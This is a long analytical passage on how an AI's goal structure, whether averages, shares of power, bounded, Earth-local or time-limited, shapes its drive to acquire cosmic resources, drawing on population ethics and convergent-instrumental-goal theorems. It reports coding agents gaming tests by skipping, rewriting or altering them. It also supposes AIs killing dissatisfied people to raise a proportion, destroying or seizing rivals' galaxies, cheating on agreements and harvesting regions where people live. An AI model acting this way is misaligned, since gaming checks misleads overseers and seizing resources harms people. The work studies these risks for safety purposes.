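Averages work in much the same way. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1 each. We can either raise them all to 2 or add any number of new people at 1.5. Someone who cares about total welfare should add people if there is room for more than about 6.7 billion. Someone who cares about average welfare should never add them, because no number of newcomers at 1.5 can lift the average to 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the average view even prefers a single person to any population of very good lives, if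 that person's life is slightly better.

An AI with a goal about proportions can be dangerous even if it needs few galaxies. An AI that counts satisfied minds gains nothing from the death of a dissatisfied one unless it can use the resources this frees. An AI that cares about the share of satisfied minds gains as much from removing 727 million dissatisfied people as from satisfying 720 million of them, and removing them may be much easier.

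Today's AI systems sometimes take a similar shortcut on a far smaller scale. The share of tests that a program passes is a proportion, and a skipped test can drop out of the denominator. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, lists skipping tests, rewriting them and changing their expected outputs among the ways agents tamper with the standard for judging their work. This suggests that an AI may find it easier to change what is counted than to fix the fault, though it doesn't show that any coding agent has a proportion as its ultimate goal.

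### Who stays in the average

Whether removing people raises the average depends on whether the dead still count toward it. As Hurka showed in *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982), "average happiness" can mean several things, and critics often don't say which one they are attacking.

Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. One rule averages happiness among the people alive at each moment, then adds up these averages over time. Under this rule, killing the person on 900 is an improvement. Another rule adds up the happiness in each life and averages these totals over everyone who ever lives. Killing the person is then a mistake, because their life still counts towards the average but contains less happiness.

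*Sum of Averages*, a later defence of an average view, lists the complaint about killing as one of four standard objections, under the name "Early Death". It proposes judging each life by its lifetime wellbeing and assigning that life to the time when it starts, so an early death doesn't remove anyone from the average.

If the average includes the dead, whether an AI has reason to settle space depends on how happy past lives were. Suppose past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and new ones would contain 90,000. Hurka points out that under the lifetime rule, we should then stop having children, even though they would be very happy. An AI that followed this rule would leave every galaxy empty. If past lives were worse than the new ones would be, the AI would have a reason to expand. It can't convert or remove people who are already dead, so it could only dilute their share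 of the average by adding happier lives.

The moment-by-moment rule doesn't favor a larger population at any one time, but it rewards a longer history, because each extra year adds that year's average happiness to the sum. Hurka notes that a long enough history of barely positive years would score higher than a shorter one of great happiness. An AI with this goal could keep one contented village and still want another galaxy, if the galaxy's energy could keep the village going for longer. Averaging over time as well as over people removes this reason to want more resources, but it also makes extinction the better outcome when every future year would be a little less happy than the past.

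### Rivals

Bostrom observes that people gather much of their wealth for social reasons, such as gaining status and friends. Economists call something a *positional good* if its value depends on how much other people have. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck's *Revisiting Positional Choice* (2024) asked a large sample of Germans to choose between having more than others and having a larger amount that was still less than others had. They chose the relative advantage most often for household income and their children's IQ.

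Technology can't make such goods plentiful. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest. Even people who could turn a mountain into candy couldn't all win. Forethought suggests that someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has.

An AI might want its share of power to be as large as possible. If it holds R galaxies and its rivals hold S, its utility is

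U(R) = R / (R + S),

and the marginal value of one more galaxy is

S / (R + S)².

Without rivals, S is zero and so is the marginal value of more resources, because the AI already has 100% of all power even if it holds only one asteroid. An AI that valued the number of galaxies it held would want more whether or not it had rivals.

If the AI has one galaxy and then discovers a rival with a billion, its share falls from 100% to about a billionth. Settling the other 19 billion galaxies would raise its share to 95%. Its goal hasn't changed, but almost all the utility it can get now depends on galaxies it had no use for before the discovery.

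Suspicion can have the same effect. If the AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that such a rival exists, taking the 19 billion galaxies would raise its expected share by just under one in a million. It will expand if the risk of losing everything is smaller than that. The AI that wanted to keep its car red sought extra galaxies to survive an alien attack. An AI that wants a larger share has a reason to take them even if the aliens never attack, because the aliens' holdings alone reduce its share.

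The AI can also raise its share by reducing S. Destroying one of the rival's galaxies adds about R / (R + S)² to the AI's share, which is R/S times as much as settling an empty one. If the AI has nine billion galaxies and the rival has one billion, destroying a galaxy adds nine times as much as settling one. Wiping out the rival would take the AI's share from 90% to 100%, while settling ten billion more galaxies would take it only to 95%. An AI that is behind gains more by settling empty galaxies than by destroying its rival's. Whether it is ahead or behind, it gains the most per galaxy by capturing one from the rival, which combines both gains.

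### How far the race goes

Economists use the same formula for *Tullock contests*, in which each competitor invests effort and receives a share of a prize in proportion to it. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) uses Bitcoin miners as an example, since a miner's expected reward is proportional to the computing work they do.

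Suppose the AI loses a millionth of the value of the whole prize for each galaxy it takes. It should expand until the next galaxy would gain it less than it loses, so its best holding is √(1,000,000 × S) − S galaxies, or zero if this is negative.

| Rival's galaxies | AI's best holding | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As little as possible, but not nothing | 100% |
| 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
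| 250,000 | 250,000 | 50% |
| 810,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

The AI wants 999 galaxies if its rival has one, but none if its rival has a million, because the benefit of even a first galaxy would not exceed the effort of acquiring it. In the top row, the AI has no best choice. Any speck of matter wins the whole prize, as Elkind and colleagues note, and half a speck would win it with less effort. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) finds the same lack of a best choice in its model of contests between teams.

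Elkind and colleagues prove that competitors in such a race who gradually move towards their best response approach a single equilibrium, provided that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. For two AIs facing the costs in the table, the equilibrium is 250,000 galaxies each. If the cost were only a trillionth per galaxy, both would continue until they had used up the 20 billion.

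With 250,000 galaxies each, both AIs have half the power, and each has used up the equivalent of a quarter of the prize. They would also have half the power each if they had one galaxy each. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports Bostrom's point that some competition is a failure of coordination, and that people who agreed to stop would have time for better things. Two AIs that care only about their shares could in principle agree to leave nearly the whole universe alone, but two paperclip maximisers could not, because each empty galaxy would be a loss to both.

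If two AIs agree to stay small, each can gain a lot by cheating. When each has one galaxy, an AI that secretly takes a second raises its share from a half to two-thirds, whereas taking one more when each has ten billion adds only 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to its share. The AIs would need very reliable ways to check on each other before they could stay small.

Growth doesn't ease this conflict as it eases others. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on why AI-driven abundance could reduce conflict, considers two parties with logarithmic utility whose total resources grow a thousandfold. A party that keeps its half gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Taking 90% instead would raise the gain only to about 7.5, too little to justify a war. A party that cares about its share gains nothing from the growth itself, and going from 50% to 90% is worth as much to it as before. The essay accepts that concern for relative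 status limits its argument, and that a desire for power over others remains a problem. This limit could become more important with time if the economist Fred Hirsch was right. According to The Economist, he argued in 1977 that positional goods make up a growing part of what people want as they get richer.

Some positional goals have a stopping point. An AI that only wants to hold more than its rival, by any margin, needs just one galaxy more than the rival has. If the rival is still growing, the AI can secure its lead for good by taking one more than half of the 20 billion galaxies, assuming the rival can't draw on galaxies beyond them.

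## How a vast universe out of reach changes the curve

An AI that wants the largest share of power has to care how much its rivals hold, even if it never meets them. Other goals can also depend on distant things, and most of the universe is too far away for any AI from Earth to affect. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, while light from about 400 billion has had time to get here. Because space looks so flat, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the whole universe is at least 154 times the size of the reachable part, with no known upper limit. Any paperclips or happy minds beyond reach will exist whatever the AI does. Things that are relevant to a goal and exist regardless of the AI make up the goal's *background*.

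Whether the unreachable universe affects an AI's demand for galaxies depends on what the AI's goal counts. One AI might want the universe to contain many paperclips, whoever makes them, while another might want to make many itself. If both goals are linear, they lead to the same choices, because the unreachable paperclips add the same amount to every option. If both are curved, the unreachable paperclips determine where on the curve the AI that counts all paperclips starts, but they don't affect the AI that counts only its own.

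### A short stretch of a long curve

Suppose an AI has a logarithmic goal that counts every paperclip in existence. It has filled R galaxies with clips, and aliens beyond its reach have filled B. Its utility and the marginal value of its next galaxy are

U(R) = ln(B + R) and U′(R) = 1 / (B + R).

Without aliens, the marginal value of a galaxy falls 20-billionfold between the first and the last. If the aliens have a million times as many galaxies as the AI could ever reach, it falls by only one part in a million. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, and every outcome the AI can bring about lies on a very small piece of this one.

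The AI then gambles almost like one with linear utility. It would want a guarantee of about 2,500 fewer than 10 billion galaxies to give up an even chance of getting every reachable galaxy or none. The logarithmic AI without a background would want only a fifth of a galaxy to give up a similar gamble that left it with one star if it lost. The background also avoids the logarithm of zero, because an AI that loses everything still has a utility of ln B rather than negative infinity.

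### Adding lives to an average

A goal about an average changes in the same way. Say N lives with an average welfare of z exist whatever the AI does, and the AI can add n lives with a welfare of w. The average moves from z to (Nz + nw) / (N + n), a change of

n(w − z) / (N + n).

While n is much smaller than N, the denominator hardly changes, so doubling the number of new lives almost doubles their effect. Once n is much larger than N, the average is close to w and further lives barely change it.

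| New lives, compared with the background | Share of the largest possible change | Share after doubling the new lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% |
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 10 times | 91% | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% | 99.5% |

The sign of the change depends on w − z. If the background lives have a welfare of 5 and the AI can only create lives at 4, each new life lowers the average, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. A large background then makes the AI's *aversion* to expansion nearly linear. It would leave the galaxies empty, and it might use resources to stop others from filling them with similar lives.

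Carl Shulman sketched this argument in a 2014 blog post, *Population Ethics and Inaccessible Populations*. He pointed out that people who care about average welfare, or who give each extra life less value than the one before, can still put enormous weight on large future populations. Tarsney and Thomas, who found the post while revising their own paper, proved the result for a wide range of moral views.

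### What convergence means

Tarsney and Thomas say that one way of ranking populations *converges* with another if, whenever the second ranks a population X strictly above a population Y, the first does too given a large enough background population of a specified type, such as one with a certain average welfare. The size required can depend on X and Y.

In their first theorem, they prove that average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, converges with *critical-level utilitarianism*, which subtracts a fixed amount c from each life's welfare and adds up the results. On the critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. In the theorem, c equals the average welfare of the background. The sum is the n(w − z) in the formula above, with c in place of z.

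The last section compared raising ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 with adding new people at 1.5. On the average view, adding people was never the better choice. Now suppose ten trillion others, with an average welfare of 0, live out of reach. Adding people is then better on the average view if there is room for more than about 6.68 billion new people. On the critical-level view, which here is the same as adding up total welfare, the threshold is 6.67 billion.

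The theorem also shows how large the background has to be. If V is the critical-level value of a population, |X| is the number of lives in X, and V(X) is greater than V(Y), then the average view prefers X whenever

N > (|X| V(Y) − |Y| V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

If there is room for seven billion newcomers, adding them results in 17 billion people with a total welfare of 20.5 billion, while raising the existing people's welfare results in 10 billion people with a total of 20 billion. In billions, the formula gives (17 × 20 − 10 × 20.5) / 0.5 = 270, so a background population of just over 270 billion would reverse the average view's answer.

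An AI that takes gambles needs to know how much better one population is than another, not just which is better. Tarsney and Thomas therefore prove a stronger kind of convergence, in which the two views also come to agree on the relative sizes of the differences in value. If a large enough background is certain to exist, the views will also rank gambles the same way.

Many other views converge with additive ones, including several that care about equality. One exception is a rule that ranks lives from worst to best and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the life just below it. With a large background population, this rule can imply that adding one excellent life, slightly worse than the best lives elsewhere, is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it is crazy. An AI with this goal might decide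 against settling a galaxy with trillions of people because one of them would be slightly less happy than the happiest aliens.

### How large is the background?

Earth's past is the only background we can be sure of. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. The mammal total falls to about 10¹⁶ if a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, and to about 10¹³ if animals count in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

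These numbers are too small to make an averaging AI value each extra galaxy as much as the last. If each star supports ten billion minds, one galaxy supports 5 × 10²¹ at a time, ten times as many as all those vertebrates. Filling the first galaxy would therefore give about 91% of the largest possible gain in the average, and filling the second would add only another four percentage points. Shulman likewise thought that almost all of the gain could come from our own solar system, if civilisation there was stable and advanced enough.

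Tarsney and Thomas calculate how a background of this size affects a different choice, namely how much welfare the present generation should give up to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent all later generations from existing. In their example, the ten billion present people each have a welfare of 1, the 10¹⁷ who might come later would each have 2, the background's average welfare is 0, and the risk starts at 50%. The table shows the sacrifice per person that would be worth making to reduce the risk by one in a hundred million.

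| Background population | Sacrifice on the average view |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 |

Under the critical-level view, the recommended figure is 0.2 in every row. In the middle row, the background is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the possible future one. The sacrifice worth making has grown two-thousandfold, but making the future population ten times larger would hardly increase it further. The value of the future grows in proportion to its size only in the last row, where the background also exceeds the future population.

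Only other civilisations could provide a background population that large for an AI that could fill 20 billion galaxies. If they exist throughout the universe and fill their regions as densely as the AI would fill its own, at least 99% of all minds are out of the AI's reach, and the last galaxy it settles is worth about 98.7% as much as the first. But nobody has found such a civilisation, and Tarsney and Thomas call the idea entirely speculative.

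We know even less about how well the aliens live. Small wild animals often die young, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and could be slightly negative. If they make up most of the background population, adding almost any decent life raises the average. If advanced civilisations make up most of it, the average could be very high or very low, and an AI maximising average welfare couldn't tell whether using another galaxy would raise or lower it.

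Others could also exploit such an AI. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way cares about average welfare and everyone in Andromeda about total welfare. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of tiny animals with welfare close to zero and send proof. The averagers would then have to maximise total welfare at home, almost exactly as the Andromedans want. By the same logic, a civilisation that wanted its neighbours to stay small could create huge numbers of blissful minds.

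### Limits on everything and limits on one's own part

Forethought argues that many bounded moral views are linear in practice because the universe is so large. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, everything humanity could do moves us only a tiny distance along the curve, and over that distance the curve is nearly straight. Such a view would be about as hard to satisfy as one with no limit. A view is easily satisfied only if it limits the value of the *difference* humanity makes, and sets that limit low enough for us to get near it. Such a view would judge what happens in our part of the universe without regard to what exists elsewhere.

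Forethought's main objection to views that limit the difference we make is that they violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. It seems obvious that anyone who wants the world to be good should choose the dominant option.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that we can restate in galaxies of paperclips. A coin toss decides whether distant aliens fill ten galaxies with paperclips or none. An AI can either fill ten galaxies of its own for certain or take a gamble that gives it none on heads and 21 on tails.

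| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Clips made by aliens | 10 | 0 |
| Total if the AI plays safe | 20 | 10 |
| Total if the AI gambles | 10 | 21 |

Playing safe leads to a total of 10 or 20, with equal chances, and gambling leads to 10 or 21, so gambling is the dominant option for anyone who wants more clips in the universe. But an AI whose utility is D/(1 + D), where D is the number of galaxies it fills itself, plays safe, because the certain ten galaxies have a utility of 0.91 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.48.

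Two such AIs can also fill fewer galaxies in total than they could have. Suppose each can either fill 1.9 galaxies for certain or take a gamble that yields four or none, and the gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each AI prefers the certain 1.9, so together they fill 3.8. If both had gambled, they would have filled four for certain.

This is a serious problem for a moral view, because morality is supposed to be about making the world better, but it gives an AI no reason to change its goal. An AI that wants to *have made* many clips doesn't mind if the universe contains fewer of them, and Greaves and colleagues note that preferences like this do satisfy stochastic dominance when it is applied to the difference the agent makes. Forethought's proposal for paying AIs not to rebel relies on a goal of this kind, since the AI's utility depends on its own wealth, not the universe's.

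As a compromise, the AI could count everything in its future, whoever causes it, and ignore the past and the regions out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas show that an agent that averages over its future this way can work against itself. For example, today it must create either a being with a welfare of 0 who will be dead by tomorrow, or a being with a welfare of −1 who will still be alive tomorrow. Tomorrow it must add either three beings at 5 or one at 6.

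If the agent creates the being at 0, that life will be in the past tomorrow and will no longer count, so the agent will add the single being at 6. Today's average is then 3. If it creates the being at −1, it will add the three at 5 tomorrow to dilute the bad life, and today's average is 3.5. The agent therefore creates the being at −1. Creating the being at 0 and then adding the three at 5 would have given a higher average both today, at 3.75, and tomorrow. An AI that could commit itself to a plan might avoid this outcome, but two AIs with the same goal at different times might not.

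### Which curves straighten out

Forethought's argument relies on the fact that a concave function is approximately linear over small intervals. But how small the interval has to be depends on the function. For a logarithm, it has to be small compared with the total, so a larger background makes everything the AI can do count as a smaller step. For the CARA function 1 − e^(−αR), it has to be small compared with 1/α, and the background makes no difference to that. Adding a background of B gives

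1 − e^(−α(B + R)) = 1 − e^(−αB) × e^(−αR).

The background multiplies every difference in utility by the same number, e^(−αB), so the AI accepts the same gambles as before. If utility levels off over about one galaxy, the second galaxy is worth 37% as much as the first, whether the AI is alone or shares the universe with a trillion civilisations.

The table compares the last reachable galaxy with the first for several goals that count everything in the universe.

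| Goal (total in galaxies) | Background as large as the reachable universe | Background a million times larger |
|---|---|---|
| ln(total) | 50% | 99.9999% |
| total / (1 + total) | 25% | 99.9998% |
| CARA, levelling off over one galaxy | less than 10^(−8,000,000,000) | the same |
| CARA, levelling off over 20 billion galaxies | 37% | 37% |
| Capped at ten galaxies | both worth nothing | both worth nothing |

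As Forethought says, the function total / (1 + total) has an upper limit and becomes almost perfectly linear as the total grows. The CARA functions also have an upper limit, but they stay just as curved. So a limit on the value of the whole universe makes a goal linear only if the curve also flattens more and more slowly as the total grows.

With a capped goal, a background can remove the demand for galaxies altogether. If the AI wants at least ten galaxies full of clips to exist somewhere, and aliens have already filled ten, it has no reason to fill more. If it gives a 1% chance to the aliens not existing, each of its own first ten galaxies is worth 0.001 to it as insurance. But if the cap is so high that the aliens fall short of it by more than 20 billion galaxies, the AI can't make up the difference, and it wants every galaxy equally.

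Doubt about the background matters just as much for the logarithmic AI. Suppose it has filled one galaxy, gives a 99% chance to the huge background of 2 × 10¹⁶ galaxies, and gives a 1% chance to there being no clips anywhere else. The expected marginal value of another galaxy is

0.99 / (2 × 10¹⁶ + R) + 0.01 / R.

Even for the last reachable galaxy, the second term is 10,000 times as large as the first. The AI therefore acts almost as if it were alone, and its demand falls with each galaxy in the usual logarithmic way. Its demand would be nearly linear from the first galaxy to the last only if its doubt were well below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Shulman made the same point about averages. An AI can change the average far more if it is alone, so the possibility that it is alone dominates its choices. A large background therefore matters much less in practice than it would if the AI were certain of it, because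 nobody is anywhere near that sure about aliens.

Shulman also noted that the result depends on how the agent thinks about its own influence. If distant civilisations contain AIs that reason the same way, an AI might treat its decision as settling what all of them do, so their galaxies would no longer be a fixed background. A million such AIs, each with 20 billion galaxies, could change the total enormously, so the curve would matter again.

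Even if the background is certain and the goal becomes linear, the goal also becomes weaker relative to anything else the AI wants. If the background is a million times larger than what the AI can reach, all the reachable galaxies together add only about a millionth to ln(total). An AI that also assigns a utility of 0.001 to keeping one car red would give up all 20 billion galaxies to keep it red. Shulman's human example is a person who learns how little they can improve the average and decides to eat a chocolate bar instead.

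### If the universe is infinite

The background may be infinite. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that recent theories of the early universe imply infinitely many civilisations, including infinitely many exactly like ours. If so, there are probably infinitely many paperclips too.

Bostrom (2011) explains in *Infinite Ethics* why this threatens any goal that adds up value over everything that exists. In the ordinary arithmetic of infinite quantities, infinity plus any finite number is the same infinity. An AI that fills 20 billion galaxies with clips therefore leaves the total unchanged, as does an AI that does nothing. Averages and proportions don't change either, because any finite amount is a zero share of an infinite whole. Every action is then equally good, a result Bostrom calls *infinitarian paralysis*.

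Even if an AI is unsure whether the universe is infinite, any chance of an infinite total, however small, makes the expected total infinite for every option, so the AI can't choose between them by maximising expected utility. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) suggests using stochastic dominance instead. Taking a free galaxy is then still the better choice, because it leaves the infinite outcomes as likely as before and improves the finite ones. However, Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives counterexamples showing that the usual statement of the principle fails when values can be infinite, so the principle needs some repair.

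Philosophers have proposed several other ways out, which affect the demand for galaxies differently. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* names *expansionism* as the foremost. It compares two infinite worlds within a finite region and then lets the region grow. If one world is better in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better world. Once the region includes a new galaxy, it contains more clips if the AI settles that galaxy, however far the region grows, so the AI wants the galaxy.

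Expansionism makes the arrangement of things matter, which is strange for a goal about quantities. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, where two out of every three guests are happy. The manager can move guests between rooms so that only one room in three has a happy guest, without making any guest less happy. Expansionism ranks the second arrangement as worse. Similarly, an AI that could move infinitely many clips could "improve" an infinite universe by rearranging them, without making any new ones.

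Comparing two infinite worlds by matching individuals instead of places also has problems. *Infinite utility* (2021) argues that we can't pair the inhabitants arbitrarily and must match individuals who really correspond to each other. A mind that exists only because the AI settled a galaxy may have no counterpart in the world where the AI didn't settle it.

Bostrom also objects that expansionism only ranks worlds. An AI could use the ranking to decide that a free galaxy is worth having, but not how much risk to accept for one. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an agent who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world can fill this gap by applying the additive view to that part alone. An averaging AI would then add up how far each new life is above or below the background average, which gives it a perfectly linear demand for galaxies with above-average lives. This works only if the infinite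 background has an average, and the hotel shows how the average can depend on the order in which we count the guests.

Another fix is to measure the average value per unit of volume within a sphere as it grows without limit. An AI that judged the universe by this average would gain nothing from more galaxies, because any finite number of them leaves the average over an infinite volume unchanged.

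*Hyperreal numbers*, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, keep the small differences, because adding 1 to an infinitely large number makes it larger. A paperclip maker would again gain from each galaxy, and a universe-wide proportion would rise by an infinitely small amount. An AI that cares only about that proportion can still weigh one galaxy against a risk to the others, because those stakes are infinitely small too. For an AI that also wants a red car, no number of reachable galaxies can outweigh the car. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) finds hyperreals promising for infinite worlds but says the approach needs much more development before it could handle a physically realistic universe. One difficulty is that space has no natural starting point for the count.

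An AI could also ignore everything it can't affect. Its domain would then be finite again, and each goal's curve would have the same shape as before we considered the universe out of reach.

Bostrom points out that a moral theory that adds up value everywhere can't just exclude infinite amounts, but a preference can. An AI's utility function doesn't have to add up value across the whole universe. If an AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself, it can't reach an infinite total with the resources within its reach, so infinitely many paperclips elsewhere don't change its demand for galaxies.

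## Goals about Earth or about the AI itself

A goal can also leave out much of the reachable universe. An *Earth-local goal* covers only what happens on or near the Earth, such as wanting the whole planet to be a perfect garden. A *time-limited goal* has a deadline, such as making as many paperclips as possible this year. An *indexical goal* refers to the agent itself, or to its place or time, as in "let me survive" or "keep my reward signal at its maximum".

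None of these goals gives a distant galaxy terminal value, so each AI would want one only as a means to something closer by. The gardener doesn't care what grows in Andromeda, the clip maker can't reach it before the year ends, and the AI that wants reward cares only about a signal in one computer.

### Harvesting the cosmos for one planet

Bostrom argued that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers for working out better ways to use the planet, and to keep strengthening the planet's defences. He thought this could go on indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the one before, because further resources would keep getting easier to acquire.

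How much the extra computers help depends on the problem. Suppose the gardener looks for the best garden by trying every combination of a list of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so going from one galaxy's computers to those of 20 billion galaxies lets the AI add only 34 choices. Other problems get harder much more slowly as they grow, so the extra computers would help more with them. But because a planet is small, one galaxy's computers could probably solve most problems of that kind.

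### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the general argument into mathematics. Their universe has n regions, each of which is always in one of a finite number of states. At every step the AI has a set of resources. It divides them among the regions and picks an action for each region, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Eventually the AI halts, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states:

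U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The AI is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. The gardener is indifferent to every region except Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mainly had the opposite case in mind, where people live in a region the AI is indifferent to.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that produces something new and gives back everything it borrows. Their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make but later repays it. A *free lunch* doesn't even need to borrow. If we say that an AI "harvests" a region when it takes at least one action there that produces new resources, the three theorems are:

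1. Suppose the AI is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one of its best plans harvests the region.
2. Suppose a cheap lunch in such a region would pay for a better outcome elsewhere than the AI could reach without the region's resources. Then all of its best plans harvest the region.
3. The same is true if the AI does care about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's own state could matter to it.

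The second theorem follows from comparing the harvesting plan with any plan that leaves the region alone. The harvesting plan does better everywhere else and equally well in the region, because the AI values all of that region's states equally. So no plan that leaves the region alone can be one of the best.

Suppose the gardener can reach a utility of 0.90 with the resources of the solar system, and 0.91 if it also uses easily obtained resources from Andromeda. If it doesn't care what happens to Andromeda itself, it will certainly harvest it. If disturbing other galaxies lowers its utility by 0.02, the third theorem no longer applies and it may leave Andromeda alone.

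### What the theorems leave open

The gardener's reason to harvest the galaxy depends almost entirely on whether the extra resources would improve the Earth. The second theorem assumes they would. If they wouldn't, only the first theorem applies. Under that theorem, harvesting is one of the best things the AI could do, but leaving the galaxy alone is equally good.

The difference shows up in a toy example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The AI can burn a cell for one unit of energy, which ruins the cell for good, or spend one unit to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may care about some regions more than others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the AI is indifferent to just one region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all of that region's cells or all but one.

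Now suppose the AI cares only about the Earth, which has 100 cells, all showing 0. There are 20 billion other regions with 100 cells each. The AI needs 100 units of energy to turn all of the Earth's cells to 1, and it can get them by burning a single region. After that the Earth is perfect, so the AI has no reason to burn any of the remaining regions.

This happens because Benson-Tilsen and Soares made every set in their model finite to avoid the difficulties of choosing among infinitely many plans. The Earth therefore has a best possible state in the model, and an AI that can reach that state with local resources has no use for resources from elsewhere.

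Bostrom's two reasons for harvesting the cosmos, computation and defence, are also hard to express in the model. Its AI already knows the best plan, so it doesn't need computers to find it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that this amounts to near-omniscience, and that the model could represent computing power only in an ad hoc way. The regions affect one another only through the resources the AI holds, so an alien fleet can't cross from one region into the next, and an outpost in one can't protect another. The theorems therefore support Bostrom's general claim that any capable agent has reason to acquire useful resources, but they give no independent support to the claim that an AI with goals about one planet could use the resources of a cosmos.

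Assuming that the values of separate regions add up is a mild assumption for the gardener, who values only one region. But it rules out goals that compare regions, such as wanting the Earth to be the most beautiful planet in the universe. An AI with that goal might want to make other planets less beautiful.

Read strictly, the definition of a cheap lunch requires every step to return whatever resources it uses, which is more demanding than it appears from the solar panel example. A probe that burns fuel for millions of years before it returns any resources qualifies only if we count the entire expedition as one step. In the model, resources that arrive in a billion years are also as good as resources that arrive tomorrow, because utility depends only on the final state and the AI can take as many steps as it likes before it halts.

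### The journey home

A real AI has to wait for its resources. If something useful lies at a distance d, a probe needs at least d/c to get there, where c is the speed of light, and whatever it sends back needs at least as long to return. Nothing at that distance can help the Earth sooner than

2d/c

after launch. An AI that cares about the Earth for the next 100 years therefore gains nothing from anything more than 50 light years away. If its probes and cargo travel at half the speed of light, the limit falls to 25 light years, and the volume of space it can use is eight times smaller.

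| How long the AI cares about the Earth | Furthest useful distance | What lies within it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Half a light year | No star except the Sun |
| 100 years | 50 light years | Roughly 2,000 stars |
| 1 million years | 500,000 light years | The Milky Way and a few small neighbours |
| 5 million years | 2.5 million light years | Andromeda, barely |
| 1 billion years | 500 million light years | About half a million galaxies |
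| For ever | 8.25 billion light years | About 2.5 billion galaxies |

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so sending a probe there and bringing resources back would take at least 5 million years. At 80% of light speed, the speed of the fusion probes described earlier, the round trip would take 6.25 million years. If the probe sent back only information, at the speed of light, it would arrive about 5.6 million years after the probe's launch.

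The last row of the table follows from the expansion of space. Ord's sphere of reachable galaxies has a radius of 16.5 billion light years because light that leaves today can never cover more than that, measured in today's distances. Both legs of a round trip have to fit within that total, so a round trip can reach at most half as far, which gives a sphere with an eighth of the volume. If the standard model of cosmology is right, an AI on Earth could send probes to the other seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies, but nothing the probes did there could ever affect the Earth. An AI with an Earth-local goal therefore has no use for those galaxies, however long it is willing to wait.

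The deadline for returning results also weakens Bostrom's case for extra computers. The results of calculations for planning the Earth's future have to be brought together in one place. Computers in galaxies beyond the first cluster add very little to such a calculation, because they have to send their results back while the universe is still warm.

Defence doesn't require the AI to bring anything back. An outpost succeeds if it stops an intruder on its way to the Earth, and no rival can use a galaxy that the AI occupies as a base. This makes defence the stronger of Bostrom's two reasons, at least for an AI that takes the threat of aliens seriously. But the time limit still applies. An outpost 60 light years away takes at least 60 years to set up, and an intruder that it stops would have needed at least another 60 to reach the Earth. The outpost couldn't affect the Earth before year 120,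 so an AI with a 100-year goal wouldn't build it.

A goal that concerns only Earth can still have utility that grows linearly with time, if each good year adds the same amount for as long as the good years last. The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If the AI could store the rest without loss, the light from the Sun's remaining five billion years would keep the Earth lit for about 10¹⁹ years. A galaxy of 5 × 10¹¹ similar stars would add something like 10³⁰ years more, and so would the next galaxy. The AI would therefore have a use for all the energy it could bring back from other galaxies. Whether anything can last that long depends on physics, and shipping a galaxy's energy across intergalactic space might lose most of it. Still, restricting a goal to Earth does little to limit an AI's demand for resources if the goal has no time limit.

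### A fortress around a reward signal

In *reinforcement learning*, a system takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that it gets more reward. An AI trained this way might come to want the reward itself. Such an AI would be indifferent to nearly the whole universe, including the Earth, which is the closest supply of matter and energy.

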